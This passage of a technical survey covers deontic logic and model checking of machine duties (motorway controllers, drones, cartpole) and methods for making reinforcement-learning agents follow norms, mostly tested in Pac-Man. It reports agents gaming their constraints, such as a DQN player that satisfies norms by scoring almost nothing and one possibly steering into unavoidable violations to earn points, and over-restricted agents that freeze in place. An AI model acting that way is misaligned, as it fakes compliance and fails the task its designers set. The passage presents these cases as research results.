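The equivalence in step 4 is a theorem about dstit. Step 1 is the weak point, because dstit requires A's choice to guarantee the collision whatever the other drivers choose. A's braking doesn't guarantee a collision if B could have left a larger gap or C could have stopped in time, so [A dstit: p] is false in the example that motivates the argument. If A has no way to guarantee the collision, it doesn't refrain from facilitating it either, since an agent can refrain only from what it could have done.

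Shea-Blymyer and Abbas stipulate that A can facilitate the accident, but facilitating an accident doesn't guarantee that it happens. Their proof supports only the narrower conclusion that if RSS places no duty on a car concerning collisions between others, it permits the car to make such a collision *inevitable*, for example by pushing B into the path of a vehicle that can't stop.

Ordinary facilitation needs a different definition, such as the but-for test or one based on risk. The repeated-braking example is a good reason to extend the rules, but the derivation adds little to it.

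### A motorway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas implemented both algorithms in Python, using the model checker nuXmv to check the temporal formulas. They applied the algorithms to a controller that Alain Girault published in 2004 for joining, following and leaving an automated motorway. Girault had shown that no collisions occur if every car uses it.

In the first automaton, a collision can follow from almost every state because another car, which lacks the controller, might drive recklessly. Some futures are free of collisions, but the controlled car has no duty to avoid a collision, even at the next step, because none of its actions can guarantee that it will.

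More surprisingly, the car also has no duty to see to it that it never collides *given that it never collides*. In Horty's default logic, anything ought to be the case given itself. Here the condition removes the bad histories when the program compares the values of actions, but the best action must still guarantee the result, and no action does. (This condition concerns the whole future, so it falls outside the class that the conditional algorithm officially covers, but the verdict follows directly from the definition.)

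The second automaton includes another car's behaviour. A collision now requires both that the first car refuses to yield and that the other drives aggressively. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried two sets of weights, with these results at the point where the car is about to join the motorway:

| Statement | First automaton | Second automaton, yielding is best | Second automaton, not yielding is also optimal |
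|---|---|---|---|
| The car ought to avoid a collision at the next step | False | True | False |
| The car may refrain from deliberately waiting for the right of way | True | False | True |
| The car may deliberately go without waiting for the right of way | False | False | True |

The permission in the first automaton is trivial because the car waits for the right of way in every run from this state, so it never waits deliberately. The second automaton has the same states and arrows under both sets of weights, so a temporal formula such as "some future never contains a collision" has the same truth value under both. The truth values of the deontic formulas change with the weights, so these formulas are worth checking. A designer who changed the weights to make the car less timid would find out from the check that the car had lost its duty to avoid a collision.

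The same test can reveal a duty that is too strict. Suppose the car is an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the motorway early. In the first automaton, it has permission to reach the exit within four steps. In the second, polite cruising is the only optimal action, which can remove this permission even when someone urgently needs the ambulance.

### From one choice to a whole policy

These checks concern what the machine's present choice guarantees, so they don't work well for duties that carry over from one day to the next. If someone ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow and doesn't go today, it seems that they ought to go tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that this inference is valid if today's choice was optimal. But an optimal choice has to guarantee a visit on one of the two days, so if it excludes a visit today, it guarantees one tomorrow, whatever the person chooses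 then. The inference therefore yields only duties that nobody could violate. If today's choice was not optimal, tomorrow's duty may disappear.

The first checker for Markov decision processes had a similar limitation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas computed the best first action, removed the alternatives, and used the model checker PRISM to test a formula about probabilities, but they left all later choices open. A duty to reach a goal with probability at least 0.6 therefore held only if the agent would meet this bound however badly it acted afterwards.

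They also used this checker in their search for duties that interest the designer. In a pilot study, four graduate students rated duties of an agent in a grid world with a cliff. The duties selected by the search averaged 66 out of 100, and random ones averaged 13.

A designer can find a duty interesting and still misunderstand it. One selected duty was to ensure that it is *not* the case that the probability of reaching the goal is at most 0.6. In the logic used, such an upper bound is true only if no policy exceeds it, so its negation means that some policy would reach the goal more than 60% of the time. It doesn't mean that the agent will follow such a policy, though a designer could misread it as a duty to reach the goal.

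The strategic ought removes the limitation by assuming that the agent follows an optimal policy throughout. The algorithm in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2024 paper has three steps:

1. Compute an optimal policy by value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.
2. Remove every action that the policy doesn't take. What remains has probabilities but no choices.
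3. Use the model checker Storm to test whether the formula is true of what remains.

When several policies are optimal, a duty exists by definition only if all of them guarantee the result, but this program breaks the tie and checks only one. Suppose a drone has two equally good routes and one of them crosses a playground. If the program selects the other route, it reports a duty to avoid the playground that the drone doesn't have. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that the program could check every optimal policy instead. The 2021 algorithm has the opposite problem of missing duties because it keeps too many actions.

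They also checked a contrary-to-duty obligation. A drone in high wind ought to ensure that it has at least a 70% chance of reaching a checkpoint at the next step. If it ends up north of its starting point, it ought to ensure at least a 60% chance of getting back. They tested this second obligation by running the checker from the northern state. The method works for any state in the model, but being in the northern state doesn't really show that the drone violated its first obligation. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, so a drone that headed for the checkpoint and was blown north did what it ought to have done.

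To find out how the algorithm copes with a larger model, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used the cartpole problem, in which an agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole balanced on it. The model had 50,000 states, 15 actions in each state and more than 3 million transitions. They wrote 20 formulas about the angle of the pole and the position of the cart, and published times for seven of them:

| What the program tested | Time per formula |
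|---|---|
| Whether the agent has a strategy that ensures the result | 47 to 63 seconds |
| Whether the agent strategically ought to ensure it | 21 to 25 seconds |

Checking a duty was probably faster because removing the other actions left fewer than 200,000 transitions. The times are good for an old laptop processor. But Shea-Blymyer and Abbas didn't publish the verdicts, so the test shows how fast the checker runs but not whether the agent's duties were sensible. A model of a car would also be far larger, since ten measurements with ten possible values each already give 10 billion states.

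### The duty, the policy and the machine

A successful check can be mistaken for proof that a machine behaves well. It helps to separate three questions:

- Does the model imply the duty?
- Does the policy fulfil it?
- Does the model match the machine?

The drone that carries biohazardous material illustrates the first two. The designers want it to avoid a playground with a probability of at least 75%. However, the reward favours the shortest route to the hospital, and the policy with the highest reward almost never avoids the playground. By the definition of the strategic ought, the model therefore doesn't imply the duty. The check reveals this mismatch between the designers' requirement and the reward, so the designers can change the reward or the policy.

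If the agent follows the only optimal policy, the first two questions have the same answer, because its strategic duties are exactly what that policy guarantees. It therefore can't violate a duty derived from its own reward, however much harm it does. The answers can differ if the agent is still learning or its operators sometimes override it. To check whether one of these agents fulfils a duty, an engineer can restrict the model to the actions its *actual* policy takes and run the same model checker on it.

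A model checker can't answer the third question. The two motorway automata describe similar cars, but only the second can support a duty to avoid a collision at the next step, because it leaves out most of the ways another driver could cause one. If real drivers do those things, the duty holds only in the model. The cartpole model may be least accurate in situations that only a skilled agent reaches, because Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built it from recordings of an agent that acted at random. An engineer has to compare the model's predictions with the real machine's behaviour, and repeat the comparison whenever the machine or its surroundings change.

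Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, start from requirements instead of rewards. They combine deontic and temporal operators to express fairness and explainability requirements, then use an automated theorem prover to check whether a system meets them. They tested COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and a system that predicts loan decisions. Both failed some fairness and non-discrimination requirements.

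This approach mainly addresses the second question, whether a system does what it ought to do. The duties don't come from the system's own objective, so a classifier can fail the check even when it does exactly what its developers trained it to do. Under the strategic ought, an agent that follows its only optimal policy can't fail. But the verdict depends on how someone translates "fair" into a formula, so people who disagree about what fairness requires can reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

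## Making learning agents follow norms

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and uses the results to estimate how much total reward each action will bring in each state. Its policy is then usually to take the action with the highest estimate.

If the reward doesn't reflect a norm, the norm has no effect on the agent unless the designer adds it. The designer can build the norm into the training, edit the finished policy, or apply the norm when the trained agent picks an action.

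Much of the testing uses Pac-Man, a game in which a player moves through a maze and earns 10 points for each food pellet. Two ghosts move at random, and touching one normally loses the game. But for a short time after the player eats a power pellet, the ghosts are "scared", and the player can eat them for 200 points each. If a rule forbids eating ghosts, the player must give up those points to obey it.

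### Filtering actions during play

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, describe a normative supervisor, the kind of module that Hatschka and colleagues later used to compare two logics. At every step of the game, the supervisor does the following:

1. It translates the state into facts, such as where Pac-Man and the ghosts are and whether the ghosts are scared.
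2. It adds the norms and definitions that apply, written in defeasible deontic logic.
3. It runs a theorem prover to find out which of the five possible actions (four directions and stopping) are forbidden.
4. It passes the remaining actions to the agent, which takes the one that its policy rates highest.

The definitions connect the rule "do not eat ghosts" to particular moves. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within one step of the cell to the north. This definition is deliberately cautious, because Pac-Man can't tell which way the ghost will go. On a laptop, the prover took about a millisecond on average.

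If every action is forbidden, the supervisor looks for the least bad ones. It scores each action by assuming that the agent ought to take it, counting the norms that then apply, and subtracting the number that this assumption defeats. It then offers the agent the highest-scoring actions. The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts between commands in the Vedas and preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. Counting norms is quick, but it ignores how serious each one is. A designer who writes one prohibition as two separate rules also doubles its weight.

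Neufeld and colleagues trained a player to score as highly as possible and then tested it for 1,000 games under each set of norms:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts ("vegan") | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Eat no blue ghosts ("vegetarian") | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Eat no ghosts and no power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
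| Eat no ghosts and stay away from the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The vegan player won as often as before and ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games instead of about 1,740. Its score fell mostly because it earned fewer points for eating ghosts. Nearly all the recorded violations happened in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side of Pac-Man, where even stopping could lead to eating one. The same can happen in a dead end with a single ghost. Neufeld and colleagues prove that these are the only positions in which the vegan player has no compliant action.

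In earlier trials, a vegetarian Pac-Man also ate a blue ghost by accident. The two reached a power pellet at the same moment, and the ghost became scared only after Pac-Man had committed to its move. No norm forbade the move when Pac-Man chose it, so the supervisor did not filter it out.

One way to prevent these traps is to forbid power pellets, since the ghosts then never become scared. Pac-Man can win without power pellets, but seldom did. The policy often ranked a move towards a pellet first, and the supervisor removed that action. The next-ranked action was sometimes to stop, so Pac-Man stood still until a ghost caught it. The ban on whole areas was worse because some of the food that Pac-Man needed lay inside them.

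The supervisor can also apply norms that depend on earlier violations. Neufeld and colleagues tested a rule that lets Pac-Man eat any ghost once it has eaten one. Under this rule, Pac-Man broke the original prohibition 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. The researchers suggest that, because it earned points after a violation, Pac-Man learned to get into situations where violations were unavoidable. Such permissions do carry that danger, but the difference between 55 violations and the vegan player's 43 ghosts is small enough to be chance.

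A contrary-to-duty rule, which required Pac-Man to stand still if it ate a ghost, worked as intended in the one position the paper describes in detail. Pac-Man had a ghost on either side, and before the rule was added, the supervisor rated several actions as equally bad. With the rule, it recommended only stopping.

The supervisor's main weakness is that it checks only one step at a time. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car that plans a route along a private road it may not enter. The supervisor stops the car only when the car reaches that road, so the car has to turn back, which is also illegal if the road leading there is one-way. The car could have chosen another route if its planning had taken the prohibition into account from the start.

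### Penalties derived from proofs

Norm-guided reinforcement learning uses the same prover during training. Whenever the agent takes an action that the prover shows to be forbidden, it receives a penalty. The agent keeps separate estimates of its future reward and its future penalties, and there are two ways to combine them:

- *Weighted objectives.* The agent adds the two estimates together after multiplying the penalties by a weight.
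- *Ordered objectives.* The agent first finds the actions with the best estimate for the norms, then picks the one among them with the best estimate for the reward.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies comply best with the norms, because changing it multiplies every policy's total penalty by the same factor. With ordered objectives, the designer can therefore use a penalty of any size. With weighted objectives, the designer still has to choose a weight high enough that the reward doesn't outweigh a violation.

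The first test used a small grid with one ghost. The norm was that Pac-Man must be benevolent, and two definitions connected it to the game: eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. After 9,000 training games, the weighted and ordered agents behaved identically in 1,000 test games:

| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
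|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Reward and norms | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Reward and norms | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone prevented violations but made the player much worse at the game. Norm-guided training alone produced a good player that still ate a ghost in about one in seven games. Combining the two gave the best results, because the agent learned to plan around the prohibition and the supervisor blocked its remaining mistakes.

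In a larger maze with two ghosts, the ordered agent stayed where it started because any move carried some risk of a violation, and no number of points could outweigh that risk. The weighted agent won 91.9% of its games and ate 0.034 ghosts per game without a supervisor.

Neufeld then gave the weighted agent permission to eat blue ghosts, but its behaviour hardly changed. The prover applied the permission correctly, but the agent's inputs included only the number of nearby ghosts, not their colours, so it couldn't learn an exception for blue ones. With separate inputs for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ghosts per game.

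### Counting violations

Norm-guided training has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations because every forbidden action receives the same penalty. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, demonstrates this with a merchant that collects wood and ore and carries them across a map to a market. The merchant must stay out of areas where bandits attack, but if they attack it there, it must negotiate. Handing over its goods counts as negotiating.

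The merchant can't avoid the first dangerous area, so it breaks a norm there whatever it does. Fighting also breaks the duty to negotiate, but the penalty is the same and the merchant keeps its goods, so the trained merchant fought. It avoided the second dangerous area, so it had learned the main prohibition but not the duty that follows a violation.

Neufeld's solution is to count how many violations each action involves. The agent now chooses in three stages:

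1. Keep the actions with the best long-term estimate for the norms.
2. Among these, keep the actions that involve the fewest violations now.
3. Among these, take the action with the highest expected reward.

With this method, the merchant handed over its goods in the first area and avoided the second. On another map, it could either enter one dangerous area voluntarily or avoid it and have to pass through two others later. It chose to enter, because that led to fewer violations overall.

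The long-term estimate in the first stage counts *steps* that involve a violation, so a step with five violations counts the same as a step with one. Other things being equal, the agent would therefore break five norms at once rather than one norm on each of two steps. The number of violations matters only in the second stage, where it breaks ties between actions. Exact ties arise naturally on a small map but are probably rare when an agent must estimate values in a large, unpredictable environment.

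Neufeld also corrects the supervisor's definition of a violation. The original definition counted forbidden actions as violations, which worked for prohibitions but not for duties that an agent can fulfil in several ways. If singing also counts as negotiating, for example, the merchant has to hand over its goods or sing, but neither action is obligatory by itself. Under the new definition, a violation occurs when the prover can derive that something is obligatory but can't derive that it is the case. Handing over the goods and singing therefore both comply, but fighting doesn't.

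Running a theorem prover at every step of training is slow, so Neufeld calculates the number of violations in advance for every combination of relevant facts and actions. Building this table took 484 milliseconds and reduced the time for 500 training games from 733 milliseconds to about 3. The table works well for a merchant, but each additional fact doubles its size, so a designer would have to find a way to leave out impossible combinations before using it for a car in traffic.

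The logic cannot express deadlines, and its ranking of rules cannot resolve a conflict between two duties that don't contradict each other but can't both be fulfilled in practice. The norms also take priority over the agent's task even when the task is urgent and the violation would be minor.

### Why temporal-logic constraints fall short

Temporal logic can express deadlines, and engineers have methods for training agents to satisfy temporal formulas. Some methods turn the formula into an automaton that tracks the agent's progress. Others build a shield, which blocks actions likely to make the formula false.

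Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, investigate whether these methods also work for norms. They first prove that no LTL formula can directly stand for an obligation:

1. Suppose a formula meant "p is obligatory when q" and was true of exactly the runs that comply with this obligation.
2. Its negation would mean "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission not to do p.
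3. Nobody can violate a permission, so every run complies with it, and the negation would have to be true of every run.
4. A run that complies with the obligation would then make both the formula and its negation true, which is impossible.

The proof rules out a formula that both expresses the norm and identifies the compliant runs. A formula can still identify the compliant runs without expressing the norm. For example, G(q → p) is true of exactly the runs that never violate the obligation. So Governatori was right that temporal operators don't behave like "ought", and Alechina and colleagues were right that LTL can describe compliance.

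Neufeld and colleagues automate this kind of description. Their program checks every combination of facts that could label a state, using the prover for defeasible deontic logic to find those in which some obligation is unfulfilled. It then writes a formula that requires the agent to avoid them. The prover handles exceptions and definitions before the program writes the formula, so they cause no problems.

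Norms about actions are harder to handle. If a car must stop at a red light, the program at first classifies every state with a red light as a violation, because the labels describe the road but not what the car does next. It also misses violations of a ban on drinking while driving, because driving alone is not a violation. A second algorithm therefore lists the actions that are mandatory or prohibited in each state.

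Contrary-to-duty obligations are a more basic obstacle. The merchant must enter the first dangerous area, so the formula "never be in a dangerous area" is false on every run. A method that maximises the probability of making this formula true scores every policy at zero, so it can't rank a merchant that negotiates above one that fights, or even a merchant that enters one dangerous area above one that enters two. A designer could write a weaker formula for what should happen after the violation, but would then have to decide when the agent may satisfy only the weaker formula.

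### Restraining bolts

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, use temporal logic to describe violations instead of compliance. Each norm has a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks the norm. An automaton detects each violation, imposes a penalty, and resets so that it can detect further ones. They call the formulas and penalties together a normative restraining bolt.

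One of their norms requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. Its violation formula is

F(score 0 ∧ (¬ghost U score 100))

where "p U q" means that p remains true until q becomes true. In words, the game starts at a score of 0 and Pac-Man eats no ghost until it has 100 points. The state of the automaton is part of the agent's input, so the agent can learn whether the deadline still applies.

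Rewarding compliance instead would let an agent collect more rewards by prolonging the game, because an agent complies with most norms at most moments without doing anything.

Penalties can also handle conflicting norms. If one norm forbids eating ghosts and another requires it, the agent incurs the penalty for whichever norm it breaks. Choosing the size of each penalty is difficult. In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan published a method that calculates the penalties needed to enforce a strict order of priority among the norms. They report that the method needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms in a modest environment.

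A strict priority order can also be undesirable. The Pac-Man agent that followed one never left its starting position, and a self-driving car that always put avoiding collisions first would stay parked.

The 2026 method searches for suitable penalties by trial and error. It trains agents with different penalties and gives each set of penalties a score:

score = average reward ÷ highest possible reward + Σ b<sup>w(i)</sup> × compliance with norm i

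Compliance is the share of possible violations that the agent avoids, w(i) is the norm's priority level, and b determines how much each level matters. In the experiments, b was 10, so for norms at levels 1 and 2, one percentage point of compliance with the higher norm is worth ten points with the lower one. A very large b would restore the strict order, and a b near 1 would make all the norms almost equally important.

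Neufeld and colleagues used two standard methods for training neural networks to play, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The table shows some of their results, averaged over 20 trained agents that each played 10,000 games:

| Norms | Method | Missed deadlines per game | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (violations counted as if all the norms applied) | DQN | 0.647 | 3.712 | 84% |
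| Eat no ghosts | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% |
| Eat no orange ghosts | DQN | – | 0.053 | 90% |
| Eat a ghost before reaching 100 points | PPO | 0.056 | – | 83% |
| Eat no ghosts, but eat one before reaching 100 points | PPO | 0.036 | 1.032 | 82% |
| Eat no ghosts, but eat one before reaching 100 points | DQN | 0.406 | 0.093 | 18% |
| The same two norms, and stop for a turn after eating a ghost | PPO | 0.033 | 1.099 | 90% |

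The deadline has priority over the ban on eating ghosts, so the ideal player eats exactly one ghost in each game. PPO came close to this and also learned the contrary-to-duty rule about stopping, breaking it only about three times in 1,000 games.

The DQN player often complied with both norms in a different way, by scoring very little. It missed the deadline in about 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In the remaining games, at least half of the total, it did neither, which is possible only if it never reached 100 points. A player that scores so little is useless at the game, but a designer who counted only the forbidden ghosts it ate would have thought it much better than the PPO player.

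Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN on images of the game instead of a list of measurements. The agents learned the ban on eating ghosts, violating it about once in 1,000 games. They were worse at following a ban that covered only orange ghosts, because scared ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to tell apart. When the ban and the deadline conflicted, training failed. The penalty for eating a ghost is immediate, but the penalty for missing the deadline comes long after the agent passes one up.

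Two other methods for deep reinforcement learning, OFTEN-DEEPRL and policy fixes, plan corrections with answer set programming. Under the ban on all ghosts, their published violation rates are 0.06 and 0.19 per game, compared with less than 0.01 for restraining bolts. Under the ban on one colour, the differences are small, and OFTEN-DEEPRL has fewer violations than DQN with a restraining bolt. The two planning methods need an abstract model of the game and can't handle deadlines of this kind, but they learn from fewer moves.

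Restraining bolts take a lot of computation to tune. Each search tested 100 sets of penalties and trained five agents for each. The longest training runs took about five hours per agent on one processor core, so a full search could take around 2,500 hours of processor time. Tuning also doesn't guarantee compliance, because the agent still maximises a single total of rewards and penalties. If a violation earns more reward than the penalty takes away, the agent will commit it.

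### Changing a policy after training

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas change the policy after training and leave the reward and the training itself as they are. In their 2024 paper, they do this for the drone whose best policy almost never avoids the playground.

Their second algorithm starts from this policy and adjusts its action probabilities. It uses a gradient, which indicates how small changes to these probabilities would affect the result, to move the policy towards the required bound. The new policy meets the threshold of 0.75 and has a utility of about 120, compared with a maximum of 142. Keeping away from the playground therefore reduces the drone's utility by about 15%, and the designers can use this figure to decide whether to set a stricter threshold. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tested the method on 24 random grids.

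The drone now does what the obligation requires, but its rewards still don't imply the obligation. The strategic ought depends only on optimal policies, and the new policy isn't optimal, so the original check would still show no duty to avoid the playground. Retraining the drone on the same rewards could also undo the change. The designers would have to repeat the update after each round of training or change the rewards.

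A drone can also meet a probability bound in odd ways. If one route always avoids the playground and another always crosses it, the drone can meet the bound by choosing between them at random, taking the safe route three times in four. The designers may have wanted a drone that avoids the playground whenever it can and fails only in bad weather, which would require a stricter obligation.

### Learning reasons from a judge

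In all these methods, somebody has to write the norms first. The agent that Baum and colleagues propose instead learns them as default rules, with help from a human or automated judge. It works out which rules form a proper scenario and takes only actions that conform to them. When it acts wrongly, the judge tells it which reason should have determined its action.

Suppose the agent knows only that it must wait when someone is on the narrow bridge, and it waits while another person drowns. The judge points out that the danger was a reason to attempt a rescue. The agent can then add the rule "drowning ⇒ rescue" and rank it above the rule about waiting. With only a numerical penalty, the agent would learn that waiting was a mistake but might need many more cases to discover why. The agent can also use the learned rule to explain its decision in a way that a person can check.

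But a ranking based on a correction in one case applies to every case where the two rules conflict. The judge may have thought the rescue mattered more because only one person was on the bridge and a collision would have been harmless. Later corrections could make the ranking circular, with rescue above waiting, waiting above punctuality, and punctuality above rescue. Horty's logic doesn't allow this, so the agent would need some way to ask the judge which correction to withdraw.

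### Beyond games and grids

The experiments described here that train or correct an agent use Pac-Man mazes, the merchant's map or grids like the drone's. No test involves more than a handful of norms. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas timed their model checker on cartpole, a balancing problem that is closer to a physical machine, but they only checked the agent's duties there and didn't make it follow any. Neufeld and colleagues name autonomous driving as a future application.

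These methods are hard to move to real machines partly because they all require correct information about the facts. Even the Pac-Man agents that learned from images received separate, correct information about whether they had eaten a ghost. A car has to recognise a red light or a cyclist from its sensors. If it gets this wrong during training, it receives penalties for violations that didn't happen and none for some that did. A supervisor with the wrong facts can block a legal action or approve an illegal one.

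None of these experiments used a language-model agent either. *PolicyKG* used a language model to translate university policies into database checks, which is a different task from making the model obey them. A supervisor could in principle check each command a language-model agent proposes, because the prover's check doesn't depend on how the agent chose the command. But while the supervisor in Pac-Man can test all five possible actions, a language model can write any number of different commands, so a supervisor could only accept or reject the ones it proposes.

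The definitions would also be much harder to write. Whether moving north counts as eating a ghost depends on the positions of two figures in a maze, but whether sending a file counts as disclosing personal data depends on what is in the file, who will receive it and what the people concerned have agreed to. Another program would have to establish all of this before the prover could apply a rule against disclosure, and that program might itself be a language model that makes mistakes.
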